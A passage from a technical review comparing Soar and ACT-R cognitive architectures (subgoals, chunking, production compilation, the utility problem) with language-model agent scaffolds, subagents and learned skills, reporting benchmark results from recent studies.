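| ADaPT subtask | Failure of the larger task | A description of the subtask | Success or failure | On success, or at a step or depth limit |
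| Recursive language-model call | Code the model has written | The text that code passes to it | An answer, stored in a variable | When the called model answers |
| Context-folding branch | The model calls "branch" | The main thread so far, plus instructions | A short message | When the model calls "return" |
| Coding subagent | The model delegates work | Its instructions, or the whole conversation if it is a fork | A report, edited files or both | When it finishes or the scaffold stops it |

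Soar and most of these scaffolds are most alike in how they return from a subgoal. They keep the result and discard the intermediate work, which leaves the main context uncluttered.

Deciding what a subtask should inherit is harder for language models than for Soar. A Soar substate can read everything above it without extra processing, because Soar's rules match only the parts they need. A language model has to process all the text it receives, so inheriting the whole conversation loses much of the reduction in processing, but starting afresh may leave out something important. Yang and colleagues' basic design gives each new call only its own question, but when they trained a model to solve logic puzzles, they also showed every call the original puzzle. Li and colleagues found 23 cases in which the main agent's instructions to a subagent left out requirements of the task.

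Soar also controls more firmly when a subgoal ends, because it removes a substate as soon as the decision above it can proceed. Sun and colleagues found that their model often started the next job inside a finished branch instead of returning, so they had to train it with penalties for straying outside the subtask. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, Kimi Code gave 22 parts of a program to 20 subagents and waited for all of them. It assumed the subagents had two hours, but the whole job had a limit of 40 minutes. Only two subagents finished before the scaffold stopped the other 18, and the main agent never ran its planned final tests. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

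Agents working in parallel can also interfere with each other, a problem Soar avoids by having one stack of substates. Of the 804 coordination failures that Li and colleagues identified, 213 involved agents writing to the same files or workspace at once.

*Spine* (2026) argues that scaffolds should record a subtask's start and end separately from the decision to give it to another agent. Soar already separates the two, since a substate is a new context within the same agent.

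### The missing impasse

Soar's decision procedure either selects an operator or reports an impasse. A language model has no equivalent of an impasse. It assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, the software picks one, and repeating this produces text whether or not the model has the knowledge the task requires. The model can output "task failed", but it generates those words in the same way as any other answer.

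A scaffold that creates subgoals only when the model reports failure will rarely create one if the model tends to guess instead.

Soar's impasse signal does not detect knowledge that is consistent but false, or a lack of progress. Scaffold builders need substitutes for this signal, and some of them can catch errors that Soar would miss.

Failed tests are the strongest substitute where they exist, because the result doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own work. But a test comes after the action, and it may show that a program is wrong without showing which decision caused the fault. Someone also has to write the test, and the agent has to run it at the right time. Li and colleagues counted seven cases in which an agent merged code after the check that should have covered it had already run.

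Disagreement between samples can give an earlier warning. The scaffold asks the model the same question several times and compares the answers. A method called self-consistency takes the most common answer, but a scaffold could instead treat a wide spread as a reason to create a subgoal. However, different answers may be equally good, and Soar's preferences can distinguish this indifference from a tie, which a count of answers can't do. The samples may also agree only because they all contain the same mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) addresses such shared errors by discarding answers whose form suggests an error. Its method also divides the task into single steps, which makes errors easier to correct but works only for tasks that can be divided that finely.

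Stated confidence is easier to obtain, since it requires only the model's own assessment. ADaPT uses a yes-or-no version, and Prasad and colleagues found that the model's verdicts closely matched the true results in their three environments. Those environments describe the effect of each action in text, which makes success fairly easy to recognise. Prasad and colleagues warn that self-assessment may be less reliable elsewhere. *ReflexGrad* (2025) describes a scaffold that has the model score its progress from 0 to 10 at every step and marks a subgoal as failed after several attempts. This provides a signal for lack of progress, which Soar doesn't provide automatically.

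With a separate verifier, usually another model call, the model doesn't have to judge its own answer, but the verifier also gives a verdict whether or not it has enough information to do so. Wray and colleagues point out that a reflection step can be as unreliable as the answer it checks, and that checking the check could go on indefinitely. A verifier is more useful if it has evidence the first model lacked, such as a program's output.

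Without a trustworthy signal, a model's calls to itself can multiply much like Soar's empty substates. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced recursive language models with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and reports redundant calls, malformed output and very long delays. Most scaffolds limit the depth of calls. *LCM* (2026) instead requires a subagent that delegates further to hand over only part of its own job, so the chain must eventually end.

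### Commitment and reconsideration

Wray and colleagues identify another gap between ReAct and older agent designs. Soar first considers an operator as a candidate, then commits to it, and can later withdraw it if circumstances change, a stage they call reconsideration. In ReAct, the model may write that it will search for one magazine and then another, but the scaffold doesn't record this as a commitment or check later whether it still makes sense. Wray and colleagues leave it to experiment to determine whether an explicit commitment step would improve ReAct's results. They add that an agent with explicit commitments will also need a way to decide when to abandon them.

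A direct test would add the commitment step to a ReAct agent and change nothing else. ADaPT's experiments offer indirect evidence. The plan-in-advance agent in those experiments had to follow a fixed list of subtasks, so it committed to its subtasks but couldn't reconsider them. It did better than ReAct in one environment, worse in another and equally well in the third. ADaPT, which revises its breakdown of the task after a failure, did better than both in all three. But ADaPT also uses shorter plans and more levels of subtasks, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of reconsideration.

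Yuan and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, though for a different kind of agent. They compared a version of SAIGE that fixed the division of work before starting with one that could adapt. On research tasks with a fairly uniform structure, the fixed version scored 55.0 and the adaptive version 55.2. On more varied everyday tasks, they scored 68.9 and 71.8, and the gap was larger in some settings with more agents. Committing early therefore seems to lower scores mainly when tasks are unpredictable.

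Other designs schedule when the agent reconsiders its plan. *ReCAP* (2025) describes an agent that writes an ordered list of subtasks, attempts only the first, and then revises the rest. ReflexGrad protects commitments more strongly by requiring the agent to follow a plan from its slower planning process for a set number of steps. Soar needs no schedule because it withdraws a proposal as soon as the conditions for it no longer hold.

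### Goal-Oriented Graphs

A Goal-Oriented Graph stores task breakdowns outside the model. Each node is a goal, and each link points to another goal the agent must achieve first. To craft a diamond axe in Minecraft, for example, the agent needs sticks and diamonds. To mine diamonds, it needs an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ingots, which require iron ore, a furnace and fuel. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) argues that language models often know such facts but fail to keep the steps in order.

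The scaffold finds the part of the graph that matches the current goal, turns it into text and gives it to the model. In the strictest version, it also checks each proposed action against the graph and rejects any that come too early. An unmet requirement then works somewhat like an impasse, because the scaffold detects it by a fixed rule and can determine which subgoal to set. But if the model wrongly judges that a requirement has been met, the scaffold lets the agent continue and the record of its reasoning still looks sound. Leung and colleagues consider this the system's most dangerous failure, and recommend using evidence from the environment to confirm important steps.

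The evidence comes from an earlier study, *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs* (2025), which covered 66 tasks with 30 runs of each. A language model built the graph from 514 Minecraft Wiki pages and 859 recipe files. With Llama 3.2-Vision, the graph gave success rates of 72.3% on gold tasks and 66.1% on diamond tasks. With Gemma 3, the rates were 72.2% and 31.7%. No other method exceeded 7.5% on the gold tasks or 11.5% on the diamond tasks.

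These are large differences, but Minecraft suits the method unusually well because its recipes are fixed and documented, and the order of steps largely determines success. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that their results come only from Minecraft. The graph also can't be updated from the agent's experience, and it can't represent loops such as testing and repairing a program until it works.

Leung and colleagues start from the premise that language models are unreliable on long tasks, and support it mainly with research from 2023 and 2024. One of their examples is SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. In Li and colleagues' 2026 study, the three coding agents fixed 71% to 83% of a sample from the verified version of SWE-bench without subagents. The same agents completed only 7% to 25% of the longest tasks, which can require tens of thousands of lines of code, although they passed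 roughly half of the individual tests. They completed none of the tasks in another set, which required rebuilding whole programs.

The premise still holds, but for much longer tasks than before. One possible reason is that agents have trouble detecting and undoing early mistakes, as *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests. An agent with a constant 1% chance of error at each step would get through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. If early errors go unnoticed and make later ones more likely, the success rate falls faster. However, Li and colleagues' results don't show how much a goal graph would help, because some failures had other causes, such as running out of time, and the agents used far stronger models than the two in the Minecraft study.

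## How do Soar and ACT-R turn reasoning into new rules?

Soar deletes its intermediate reasoning when a substate ends, but it saves a rule that would have produced the same result directly. This is chunking, Soar's method of knowledge compilation, which means saving the outcome of slow reasoning in a form that can act at once. ACT-R's method is production compilation, which merges two rules that fire in succession into one. (Soar's literature calls a learned rule a "chunk", which is unrelated to ACT-R's chunks, the records in its declarative memory.)

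Laird and colleagues trace chunking to a 1956 psychological model of memory, in which one symbol can stand for a pattern of others. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom based a model of human practice on this idea. The time people take to do a task usually follows a power law, T = aN^(−b), where N is the number of times they have done it and a and b are constants. If b is 0.5, four times as much practice halves the time. Newell and Rosenbloom proposed that people speed up because they store more and more of the patterns they meet in a task. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) reports that Soar reproduced the power law on a task from a 1963 experiment, in which some of ten lights come on and the participant presses the matching buttons. The result depends on the assumption that reaction time corresponds to the number of decision cycles.

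### Chunking step by step

Every substate marks a gap in Soar's knowledge. The 1987 version of Soar turned the solution into a rule as follows:

1. Soar identifies a result, which is anything the substate has added to a higher state.
2. It traces the result back through the rule firings that produced it. Soar keeps a record of what each rule matched and what it added, so it can find the rule that created the result, then the rules that created what that rule matched, and so on.
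3. The trace stops at information that existed before the substate. That information supplies the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action.
4. Soar replaces identifiers, the labels of particular objects in working memory, with variables.
5. It reorders the conditions so that the rule matches quickly.

Tracing backwards keeps conditions from failed attempts out of the learned rule. The version of Soar that Laird and colleagues described in 1985 did not trace backwards, so it collected everything that any rule in the substate had examined. If Soar tried three moves and only the last worked, the rule could include conditions from the two failures and then fail to match when it should.

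Soar has to replace the identifiers with variables because it generates a new identifier each time an object enters working memory, so a rule that mentioned an old one would never match again. The same variable replaces every occurrence of an identifier, and variables that replace different identifiers must match different objects. This sometimes makes a rule too narrow, because two objects may have been different only by coincidence, but it doesn't make the rule too broad.

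The order of the conditions matters because matching works like a series of database queries. If an early condition matches only a few things, the later ones have less to search. Reordering sometimes made Soar run more than ten times faster. Laird and colleagues also had to keep rules that copy information from matching in too many ways. After a move in the eight puzzle, seven tiles stay where they were. A rule with seven interchangeable conditions for copying them could match in 7! = 5,040 ways. Soar therefore puts the copying into a separate rule with a single condition, which matches once for each tile.

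### A rule from the eight puzzle

In the eight-puzzle example, Soar tried the move "down" in a substate and scored it +1 because it put tile 6 in place. Laird and colleagues show how Soar builds a rule from that substate. Three rule firings contributed to the result:

| What the rule did | What it tested from before the substate | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the lookahead | Soar is evaluating a move on this board, with this goal | The board and the move, now selected in the substate |
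| Made the move | The blank is in one cell, and the tile to be moved is in a neighbouring cell | A new board with the two swapped |
| Scored the new board | The goal has that tile in the cell the blank occupied | A score of +1 |

The score belongs to an evaluation record in the state above, so it counts as a result. In plain English, the learned rule is:

- IF Soar is evaluating an eight-puzzle move, and the move slides a tile into the neighbouring blank cell, and the goal has that tile in that cell, THEN give the move a score of +1.

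The rule doesn't mention tile 6, the direction "down" or the positions of the other tiles, because none of the three firings tested them. It therefore works for any tile that is about to move into place, anywhere on the board. Laird and colleagues call this implicit generalisation. Soar generalises by leaving out whatever its reasoning didn't test, rather than by comparing examples to find what they have in common.

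The next time Soar evaluates such a move, the learned rule supplies the score, so the second substate doesn't arise. Soar also learns rules from the first substate, which broke the tie. These rules compare the board with the goal and add preferences directly, so a similar tie may not arise.

### Early results

In one eight-puzzle problem, Soar examined 20 states without learning. With chunking, it examined 15, because rules learned in the first few moves already helped with later ones. When it repeated the problem, it examined only the ten states on its path. In another test, Soar first practised on a puzzle with a different start and goal, then examined 16 states on the original problem instead of 20.

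Practice removed the lookahead but didn't improve the path, because the learned rules preserve the scoring rule's mistakes.

Laird and colleagues also tested chunking on R1-Soar, which configures computers. They gave it the small job from the earlier experiments and tried three different amounts of hand-written advice about choosing operators. The table shows how many decision cycles the job took.

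| Hand-written advice | Without learning | While learning | On repeating the job | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,731 | 485 | 7 | 59 |
| 2 rules | 243 | 111 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 rules | 150 | 90 | 7 | 12 |

The "while learning" figures are more informative because they show that the job contained repeated subproblems and that Soar could reuse a solution within minutes of finding it. The fall to seven cycles comes from repeating an identical job, for which Soar had saved all the answers. Soar also needed many more rules than a programmer would, because its learned rules were more specific than the hand-written ones.

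A larger version of R1-Soar processed 15 typical orders. This time Soar learned only from substates that had no further substates below them. Such rules cover small pieces of work, so they are more likely to be useful again. The first learning pass took 14% fewer cycles than the original runs. Soar took 49% fewer when it repeated the orders with the learned rules, and 84% fewer after a second learning pass. But rules learned on one order had little effect on the others, and some of them made Soar slower. This was partly because many of the program's original rules tested for particular numbers where they could have compared two values, and the learned rules inherited those tests.

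Transfer was somewhat better in Cypress-Soar, a program that designed sorting algorithms. According to Steier and colleagues, chunking cut the number of cycles by almost 70% during one first attempt at an algorithm and by 90–97% when Soar designed the same algorithm again. After designing one algorithm, Soar needed up to 20% fewer cycles to design a different one. For example, all the algorithms must handle a list with at most one item, and Soar had to work out how to do that only once.

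These experiments are good evidence that chunking stops a system from repeating the same reasoning. The evidence that chunking helps with new tasks is weaker, and the gains depended on whether the tasks shared subproblems.

Chunking can also save knowledge that comes from a person. Steier and colleagues describe a program for solving simple equations that asked for help when it couldn't choose an operator. It checked the advice in a substate before accepting it, and chunking turned the check into a rule. Another program read descriptions of puzzles in simplified English. At first it interpreted the description at every step, but it gradually learned rules nearly identical to those a programmer would have written.

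### Macro-operators

A macro-operator, or macro, is a sequence of operators that a program can use as a single operator. In the 1980s Richard Korf showed that 35 macros are enough to solve every solvable eight-puzzle problem with a given goal. The program first moves the blank to the centre, then puts tile 1 in place, then tile 2, and so on. At each stage it looks up the macro for the next tile's current position. A macro may move tiles that are already in place, but it puts them back by the end.

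Laird and colleagues reproduced Korf's table in Soar without changing the architecture. Soar learns a separate rule for each choice of move rather than storing a macro as a list of moves, and different macros can share these rules. For example, if the blank starts in the top right corner, it can reach the centre by going down and then left. If it starts in the middle of the right-hand side, it only has to go left. The same learned rule selects the move left in both cases.

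| What the macros share | Rules needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 170 |
| Identical endings | 112 |
| Also rotated or mirrored patterns for the same tile | 83 |
| Also such patterns for different tiles | 61 |

All four figures assume a rule against undoing the previous move. Without that rule, the first figure would be 230. The researchers ran only the last case and worked out the others by hand.

The saving depends heavily on how the programmer represents the board. If the board is a grid of tile numbers, Soar has to read tile numbers and absolute positions to find which tile is next to the blank, so those details end up in the learned rules. Laird and colleagues reported in 1987 that Soar needs 112 rules with that representation, but only 61 if the board separately records which cells are neighbours and where each tile belongs.

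Soar learned the whole table from three carefully selected problems, with help from a person. Some macros require a search at least eight moves deep, and Soar was too slow to find them. The person therefore told it which move to evaluate first at each tie, and Soar checked that the move worked.

The experiment also exposed a danger in compiling actions. Soar could have learned a rule that went straight from the current board to one with the next tile in place. The puzzle would then have advanced in working memory without any tile moving on the real board. Laird and colleagues avoided this by turning off chunking for the substates that carried out the moves. Laird notes that compilation in current Soar and ACT-R removes intermediate reasoning and memory retrievals, but not interactions with the environment.

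### Production compilation

ACT-R has no substates to learn from, so it works with pairs of rules. Suppose a model has to add 3 and 4, and has these two rules:

- REQUEST: IF the goal is to add two numbers, THEN request the fact about their sum.
- ANSWER: IF the goal is to add two numbers and the fetched fact gives their sum, THEN report that sum.

REQUEST fires, declarative memory returns the fact that 3 + 4 = 7, and ANSWER reports 7. Production compilation removes the request from the first rule and the test for the retrieved fact from the second, and writes the fact itself into the merged rule:

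- COMPILED: IF the goal is to add 3 and 4, THEN report 7.

If each rule and each retrieval takes 50 milliseconds, the original two rules and their retrieval take 150 milliseconds, while the compiled rule takes 50. The compiled rule also needs no retrieval, so a missing memory can't make it fail. But it works only for 3 and 4, whereas the original rules could add any two numbers whose sum was stored in the model's memory.

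Taatgen and Lee, in *Production Compilation* (2003), extend the idea to three numbers. One rule in their model requests the sum of the first two numbers, another requests the sum of that result and the third number, and a last rule gives the answer. If the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, ACT-R can merge the first two rules into one that applies when the first two numbers are 1 and 2 and requests the sum of 3 and the third number. Merging this with the last rule gives a rule that answers 6 directly when the numbers are 1, 2 and 3.

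An ACT-R rule can make at most one retrieval request, and compilation preserves this limit. A merged rule for adding three numbers can't retrieve two sums, so at least one of them must already be part of the rule. People therefore learn such rules only for combinations that come up often. Taatgen and Lee suggest that people probably learn one for 1, 2 and 3, but not for 9, 3 and 4. They argue that older learning mechanisms, including chunking, could produce a rule for adding any three numbers in one step, which people generally can't do even after long practice.

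The same process can turn instructions into skill. Taatgen and Lee modelled people learning a simplified air traffic control game, in which players must land planes on suitable runways before the planes' fuel runs out. At first the model stores the instructions as facts. One general rule fetches the next instruction, another fetches the location of the place it mentions, and a third moves the eyes there. After compilation, a single rule is enough: IF you have to land a plane, THEN look at the bottom left of the screen. Taatgen and Lee report that, given these general rules and their analysis of the instructions, the model learned the task as well as people did.

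Production compilation replaced a more ambitious design from the 1980s. Anderson's ACT* system, a predecessor of ACT-R, had one mechanism for putting facts into rules, another for merging a series of rules into one, and two more for making rules more general or more specific. Anderson later abandoned this design because it lacked empirical support and often produced faulty rules, some of which made the system loop endlessly or stop too early.

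### Gradual and immediate learning

ACT-R doesn't normally use a compiled rule straight away. The new rule competes with the first rule of the original pair but starts with a low utility, so the original pair usually fires again. Each time it does, ACT-R creates the same compiled rule again and raises the utility of the existing copy. After enough repetitions, ACT-R selects the compiled rule instead.

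This fits how people gradually improve with practice. It also limits the damage from a bad rule, because one unusual experience isn't enough to change the model's behaviour.

Soar's rules fire in parallel, so a learned rule fires as soon as its conditions hold, without competing with the reasoning it replaces. If its result settles the decision, Soar doesn't reach an impasse and the old reasoning never starts. One experience is therefore enough to change what Soar does, which is convenient for an agent but less realistic as a model of people. Laird reports that when researchers tried to match human learning closely, they had to modify Soar so that it learned a rule several times before using it.

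### Overgeneral rules

A learned rule is overgeneral if it applies in situations where the original reasoning would have given a different answer. Steier and colleagues trace most of Soar's overgeneral rules to results that depend on having nothing left to do. Suppose Soar is looking for the largest number in a set containing 3, 8 and 5. It compares the numbers one at a time, keeps the largest so far, and answers 8 when there are none left. Soar can trace the comparisons that favoured 8, but the answer also depended on there being no other numbers in the set. A learned rule without that condition could choose 8 from a set that also contains 9.

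In principle, Soar could work out why no more rules fired and add the reasons to the new rule as conditions. Steier and colleagues judged this computationally intractable and expected that the resulting rules could be slower than the original reasoning. They were looking instead for ways to recover from a bad rule. Some overgeneral rules sent R1-Soar down the wrong path in tests, and it took extra time to recover.

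ACT-R can learn overgeneral rules too. In the air traffic game, a model that retrieves a memory of landing a DC-10 on the short runway may compile it into a rule that always lands DC-10s there, although the weather sometimes makes this illegal. Taatgen and Lee attribute the error to the strategy of copying past successes, not to compilation. That is a fair account of where the error starts, but the compiled rule skips memory retrieval, so a later, contrary experience can't influence the choice unless the original rules are selected again. ACT-R's noisy, gradual selection makes that possible, and the utility of a rule that leads to penalties should fall.

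Even a correct rule can make performance worse. Tambe and Rosenbloom's *On the Masking Effect* describes cases in which a learned rule supplies a solution, so the system misses a better one that its original reasoning could have found. For instance, a robot that has learned a route to a room may keep using it even when it starts from a place with a shorter route. In Soar, the learned rule prevents the impasse, and without an impasse Soar doesn't search for alternatives.

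### The utility problem

A system must check whether a learned rule applies, and it pays for that check even when the answer is no. If the checks cost more time than the rule saves, learning makes the system slower. Researchers call this the utility problem. (Here "utility" means the time a rule saves overall, not the number ACT-R uses to choose between rules.)

Steven Minton studied the problem in PRODIGY, a planning program developed at Carnegie Mellon. PRODIGY learned by explaining why a choice had succeeded or failed and turning the explanation into a rule, a method closely related to chunking. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, set the standard that the total benefit of using such knowledge must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Minton expressed this as a formula:

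Utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average match cost

The average saving is the time the rule saves when it applies, the frequency of use is the proportion of tests in which it applies, and the match cost is the time each test takes. Suppose a rule saves two seconds when it applies but applies only once in 100 tests, and each test takes 0.03 seconds. Its utility is 2 × 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.01 seconds per test, so the program would be faster without it. If the rule applied twice in 100 tests, its utility would be +0.01 seconds per test and it would be worth keeping.

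PRODIGY estimated these quantities as it worked and discarded rules with negative utility. Minton's full evaluation, published in 1990, used problems about stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling a machine shop. PRODIGY solved them faster with the rules it had kept than with no learned rules, and it did worse when it kept rules without estimating their utility.

The estimates were rough. *COMPOSER*, a paper on a later learning system of the same name, criticises PRODIGY for using single examples to learn about the range of problems it would face. The paper also defines a rule's utility relative to the rest of the planner. A rule that saves two seconds on its own may save nothing if another rule already prevents the same mistake, so adding up separate estimates can give the wrong total. COMPOSER adopts a rule only when the rule is likely to improve the current planner.

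### Expensive learned rules

Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom found an especially severe form of the problem in Soar. Their 1990 paper showed that chunking could reduce the number of decision cycles and still make the program take much longer to run, because a few of the learned rules took extremely long to match. The early results for the eight puzzle and R1-Soar counted states or decision cycles, so they couldn't show this slowdown.

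A route across a grid shows how a rule can become so slow to match. Each cell in the middle of the grid has four neighbours. In a substate, preferences can guide Soar from one cell to the next. A rule learned from a ten-step route may contain ten conditions, each requiring that one cell is a neighbour of the previous one. The matcher doesn't use the preferences that guided the original search, so it may have to follow every combination of neighbours, producing as many as 4^10, or about a million, partial matches for one rule. The search then happens in the matcher, where Soar can't direct it or stop it early.

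To limit the work of matching, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom restricted what rules can express. They allowed each attribute of an object to have only one value. For example, a cell could have one north neighbour, one east neighbour and so on, instead of four values for "neighbour". Each condition then extends a partial match in at most one way, so the work of matching grows only in proportion to the number of conditions.

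This makes Soar's rules less general. A rule for going north and then east no longer covers going east and then north, so Soar needs more rules and more experience to learn them. Programmers also have to represent sets of objects less directly. The tradeoff is worthwhile for an agent that has to respond in real time, because one very slow match can hold up everything it does.

In ACT-R, each buffer holds one chunk and each rule can make only one retrieval request, which similarly limits the computation needed to match a rule. Taatgen and Lee consider the resulting compact rules an advantage over ACT* and Soar, which could both build ever larger rules that were intractable to match.

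Later work on Soar reduced the computation that learned rules needed, without relying only on restrictions. Researchers analysed chunking as a series of transformations and changed the ones that could make a learned rule take more computation than the reasoning it came from. In the tasks they tested, Soar was then consistently faster after learning than before. Many rules together can also slow a system down, even if each takes little computation, but in 1995 Robert Doorenbos showed that Soar programs with a redesigned matcher could learn more than 100,000 rules with little slowdown.

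Soar can also forget rules it has learned. Laird describes an activation value for each one, which Soar can use to remove rules it rarely needs. If Soar still has the knowledge it used to learn a deleted rule, it can relearn the rule by repeating the reasoning when it reaches the same impasse again.

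## Can a language-model agent turn its reasoning into reusable skills?

Yes, but the methods that work best so far start from a task the agent has already completed. When models wrote skills in advance from general knowledge, the skills usually made their results worse.

A scaffold can save the result of a model's reasoning as natural-language notes, as code, or in the model's weights. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) make much the same division in *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, and add that many systems mix the forms.

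| Where the result goes | What happens next time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | The model reads them and works out each action | The model has to interpret the notes every time |
| Code | The model calls a program that carries out many steps | The program can fail when circumstances change |
| Weights | The model answers without looking anything up | Training is expensive, and its effects are hard to inspect or undo |

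### Reflexion, ExpeL and Voyager

Three systems from 2023 recorded what an agent learned as notes or code. In Reflexion, the model reviews its attempt at a task, writes down what to do differently, and reads that advice when it tries again. ExpeL has an agent attempt a set of training tasks, then extracts general insights from its successes and failures. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, sets itself increasingly difficult tasks, writes a JavaScript program for each one, and stores the programs that work.

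In 2025 Wray and colleagues compared these systems with knowledge compilation in Soar and ACT-R. They found that Reflexion's notes help an agent retry the same task but do little for other tasks. ExpeL came closest to knowledge compilation, but it needs a separate training stage, whereas Soar and ACT-R learn while they work. They counted Voyager as an example of turning reasoning into another form. But they concluded that few researchers had studied the direct equivalent of chunking, in which an agent saves its reasoning as it works and can reuse it immediately.

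### The Agent Skills format

Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, a standard format for skills, in October 2025. According to *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the company published the format as an open standard that December and donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026. Claude Code and Codex can both load skills in the format.

A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which has a name and a short description, followed by instructions for a type of task. The folder can also hold programs, templates and reference documents. At first the scaffold shows the model only the name and description. The model opens the instructions if the description seems to fit the task, and the other files if it needs them. This is called progressive disclosure, and it keeps most of the skill library out of the context window.

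The description works somewhat like the IF part of a production rule, and the instructions like the THEN part. Soar's matcher finds every rule whose conditions hold, but a language model has to judge whether a description is relevant and may miss one that is. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this on 84 tasks. Agents did best when the scaffold told them to load the right skills. They did substantially worse when they had to decide for themselves, and worse still when the scaffold added irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000.

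The format specifies how to package a skill but not how to learn one. In most deployments, people write the skills.

### SKILL-DISCO

*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce skills automatically from successful runs. The method is for environments with a finite number of states, where each action has a predictable result. In such an environment, a successful run is a path from a starting state to a goal.

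Suppose an agent in a household game finds a book after searching two drawers, a desk and a bed. In another run it finds a mug after searching two shelves and two drawers. The paths are different, but the procedure is the same:

```
repeat
    go to the next location
    if it can be opened, open it
    check for the object
until the object is found
take the object
```

SKILL-DISCO extracts such procedures in five stages:

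1. A language model rewrites each successful run as a Python-like program, with loops, branches, and variables in place of particular objects.
2. It divides each program into subgoals, such as finding an object or heating it, and discards pieces that consist of a single action.
3. It groups pieces from different runs that share the same control flow, and keeps the groups that cover many runs.
4. It writes a specification for each group, including the skill's name, its inputs, and what must be true before and after it runs.
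5. It writes the skill as a Python program and tests it on tasks set aside for the purpose. The test checks that the program runs, achieves the specified result and saves actions. If the program fails, the model gets a limited number of chances to repair it.

Soar can generalise from one example because it records which facts its rules tested. SKILL-DISCO has no such record of the model's reasoning, so it compares many runs to find what they have in common. Its programs still act on the environment and check what they find at each location, so they avoid the danger of skipping real actions, which Laird and colleagues found in the eight puzzle.

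Guo and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on the household game ALFWorld and on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. They added the skills to a ReAct agent and to CodeAct, an agent that writes its actions as code. The test tasks were separate from those that supplied the skills.

| Agent | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld turns | WebArena success | WebArena turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
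| ReAct | 82.0% | 19.3 | 23.9% | 5.9 |
| ReAct with skills | 92.4% | 8.8 | 29.1% | 5.1 |
| CodeAct | 96.3% | 3.6 | 20.0% | 10.9 |
| CodeAct with skills | 99.3% | 3.2 | 22.9% | 8.5 |

Five skills were enough for ALFWorld, and they also transferred to weaker models. The library built with GPT-4o raised the success rate of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 54.5% to 98.5%.

When Guo and colleagues made skills from individual runs without comparing the runs, they got 43 overlapping skills, and CodeAct's success rate fell to 53.0%, far below its score with no skills. The agent often chose the wrong version of a skill. When they compared runs but left the skills as written descriptions, the success rate was 97.0%. Finding the procedure the runs had in common therefore mattered much more than turning it into code, although ALFWorld leaves little room for improvement above 97%.

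ALFWorld also suits the method because many of its tasks can use the same search procedure. On WebArena the gains were smaller, and 21.5% of skill calls ended in an error. Guo and colleagues say the method doesn't help with open-ended writing, or where successful runs are too rare to compare.

### Deciding which skills to admit

A language model's account of a run is less dependable than Soar's record of its rule firings, because it may include steps that didn't affect the result or omit one that did. Scaffolds therefore need to test new skills. SKILL-DISCO runs each skill on fresh tasks, but doing so isn't always practical.

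Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Pro*, use old runs instead. Each skill is a short text that specifies when to start, what to do and when to stop. After a batch of runs, a language model suggests how to improve a skill and writes several revised versions. The scaffold gives each version a score, J, without running it:

J = average of min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A)

The average is over the actions in the old runs. The advantage, A, measures how far the rewards after an action were above or below a running average. ρ is the probability that the model would choose the action with the revised skill, divided by the probability with the old one. The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow range around 1, so a revised skill can't gain much by making one successful action far more likely.

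If one action had an advantage of +0.5 and another had −0.5, a revision that made the good action 10% more likely and the bad one 10% less likely would score (0.55 − 0.45) / 2 = +0.05. Skill-Pro accepts the highest-scoring revision only if its score is above zero.

Under this formula, a positive score doesn't always mean that the revision should do better than the old skill, though Mi and colleagues interpret it that way. If a revision changes nothing, ρ is 1 for every action and J is the average advantage. This average is positive after an unusually good batch of runs, so a useless revision could pass.

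The test still helped in their experiments. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, Skill-Pro's average score was 0.606 with the test and 0.453 without it. An agent that kept its original skills unchanged scored 0.482, higher than the agent that learned without the test. Skill-Pro also removes skills whose results in use are no better than average. When Mi and colleagues replaced this rule with one that removed the oldest skills, the score fell to 0.439.

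Zep, a company that sells memory services for agents, admits skills on the strength of evidence from earlier runs. Chalef and colleagues, who work there, describe a compiler that learns only from successes confirmed by a tool, an authorised person or an outside system. Each claim in a new skill must cite events from the record. One confirmed success is enough to admit a skill, but its later results affect how prominently it appears in searches. Its weight is:

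w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

Here n is the number of tasks that support the skill, counting a retried task only once. Of the t later uses with a confirmed outcome, s succeeded. The constant k sets how much the original evidence counts. If k is 4, a skill with one supporting task starts at 0.5. Four successful uses would raise it to 0.75, and four failures would lower it to 0.25. ACT-R adopts a compiled rule in a similarly gradual way.

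### Do models benefit from skills they write themselves?

The main evidence against self-written skills comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a collection of professional tasks with automatic tests. The study compared agents with no skills, with curated skills that people had reviewed, and with skills the agents wrote themselves. In its first version, curated skills raised the pass rate by 16.2 percentage points on average and self-written skills lowered it by 1.3.

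A later version covered 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Curated skills raised the pass rate by 16.6 points on average. Li and colleagues tested self-written skills with three of the combinations:

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
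| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Li and colleagues had changed the procedure, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the benchmark's tasks also changed between versions. The larger losses therefore don't mean that models became worse at writing skills.

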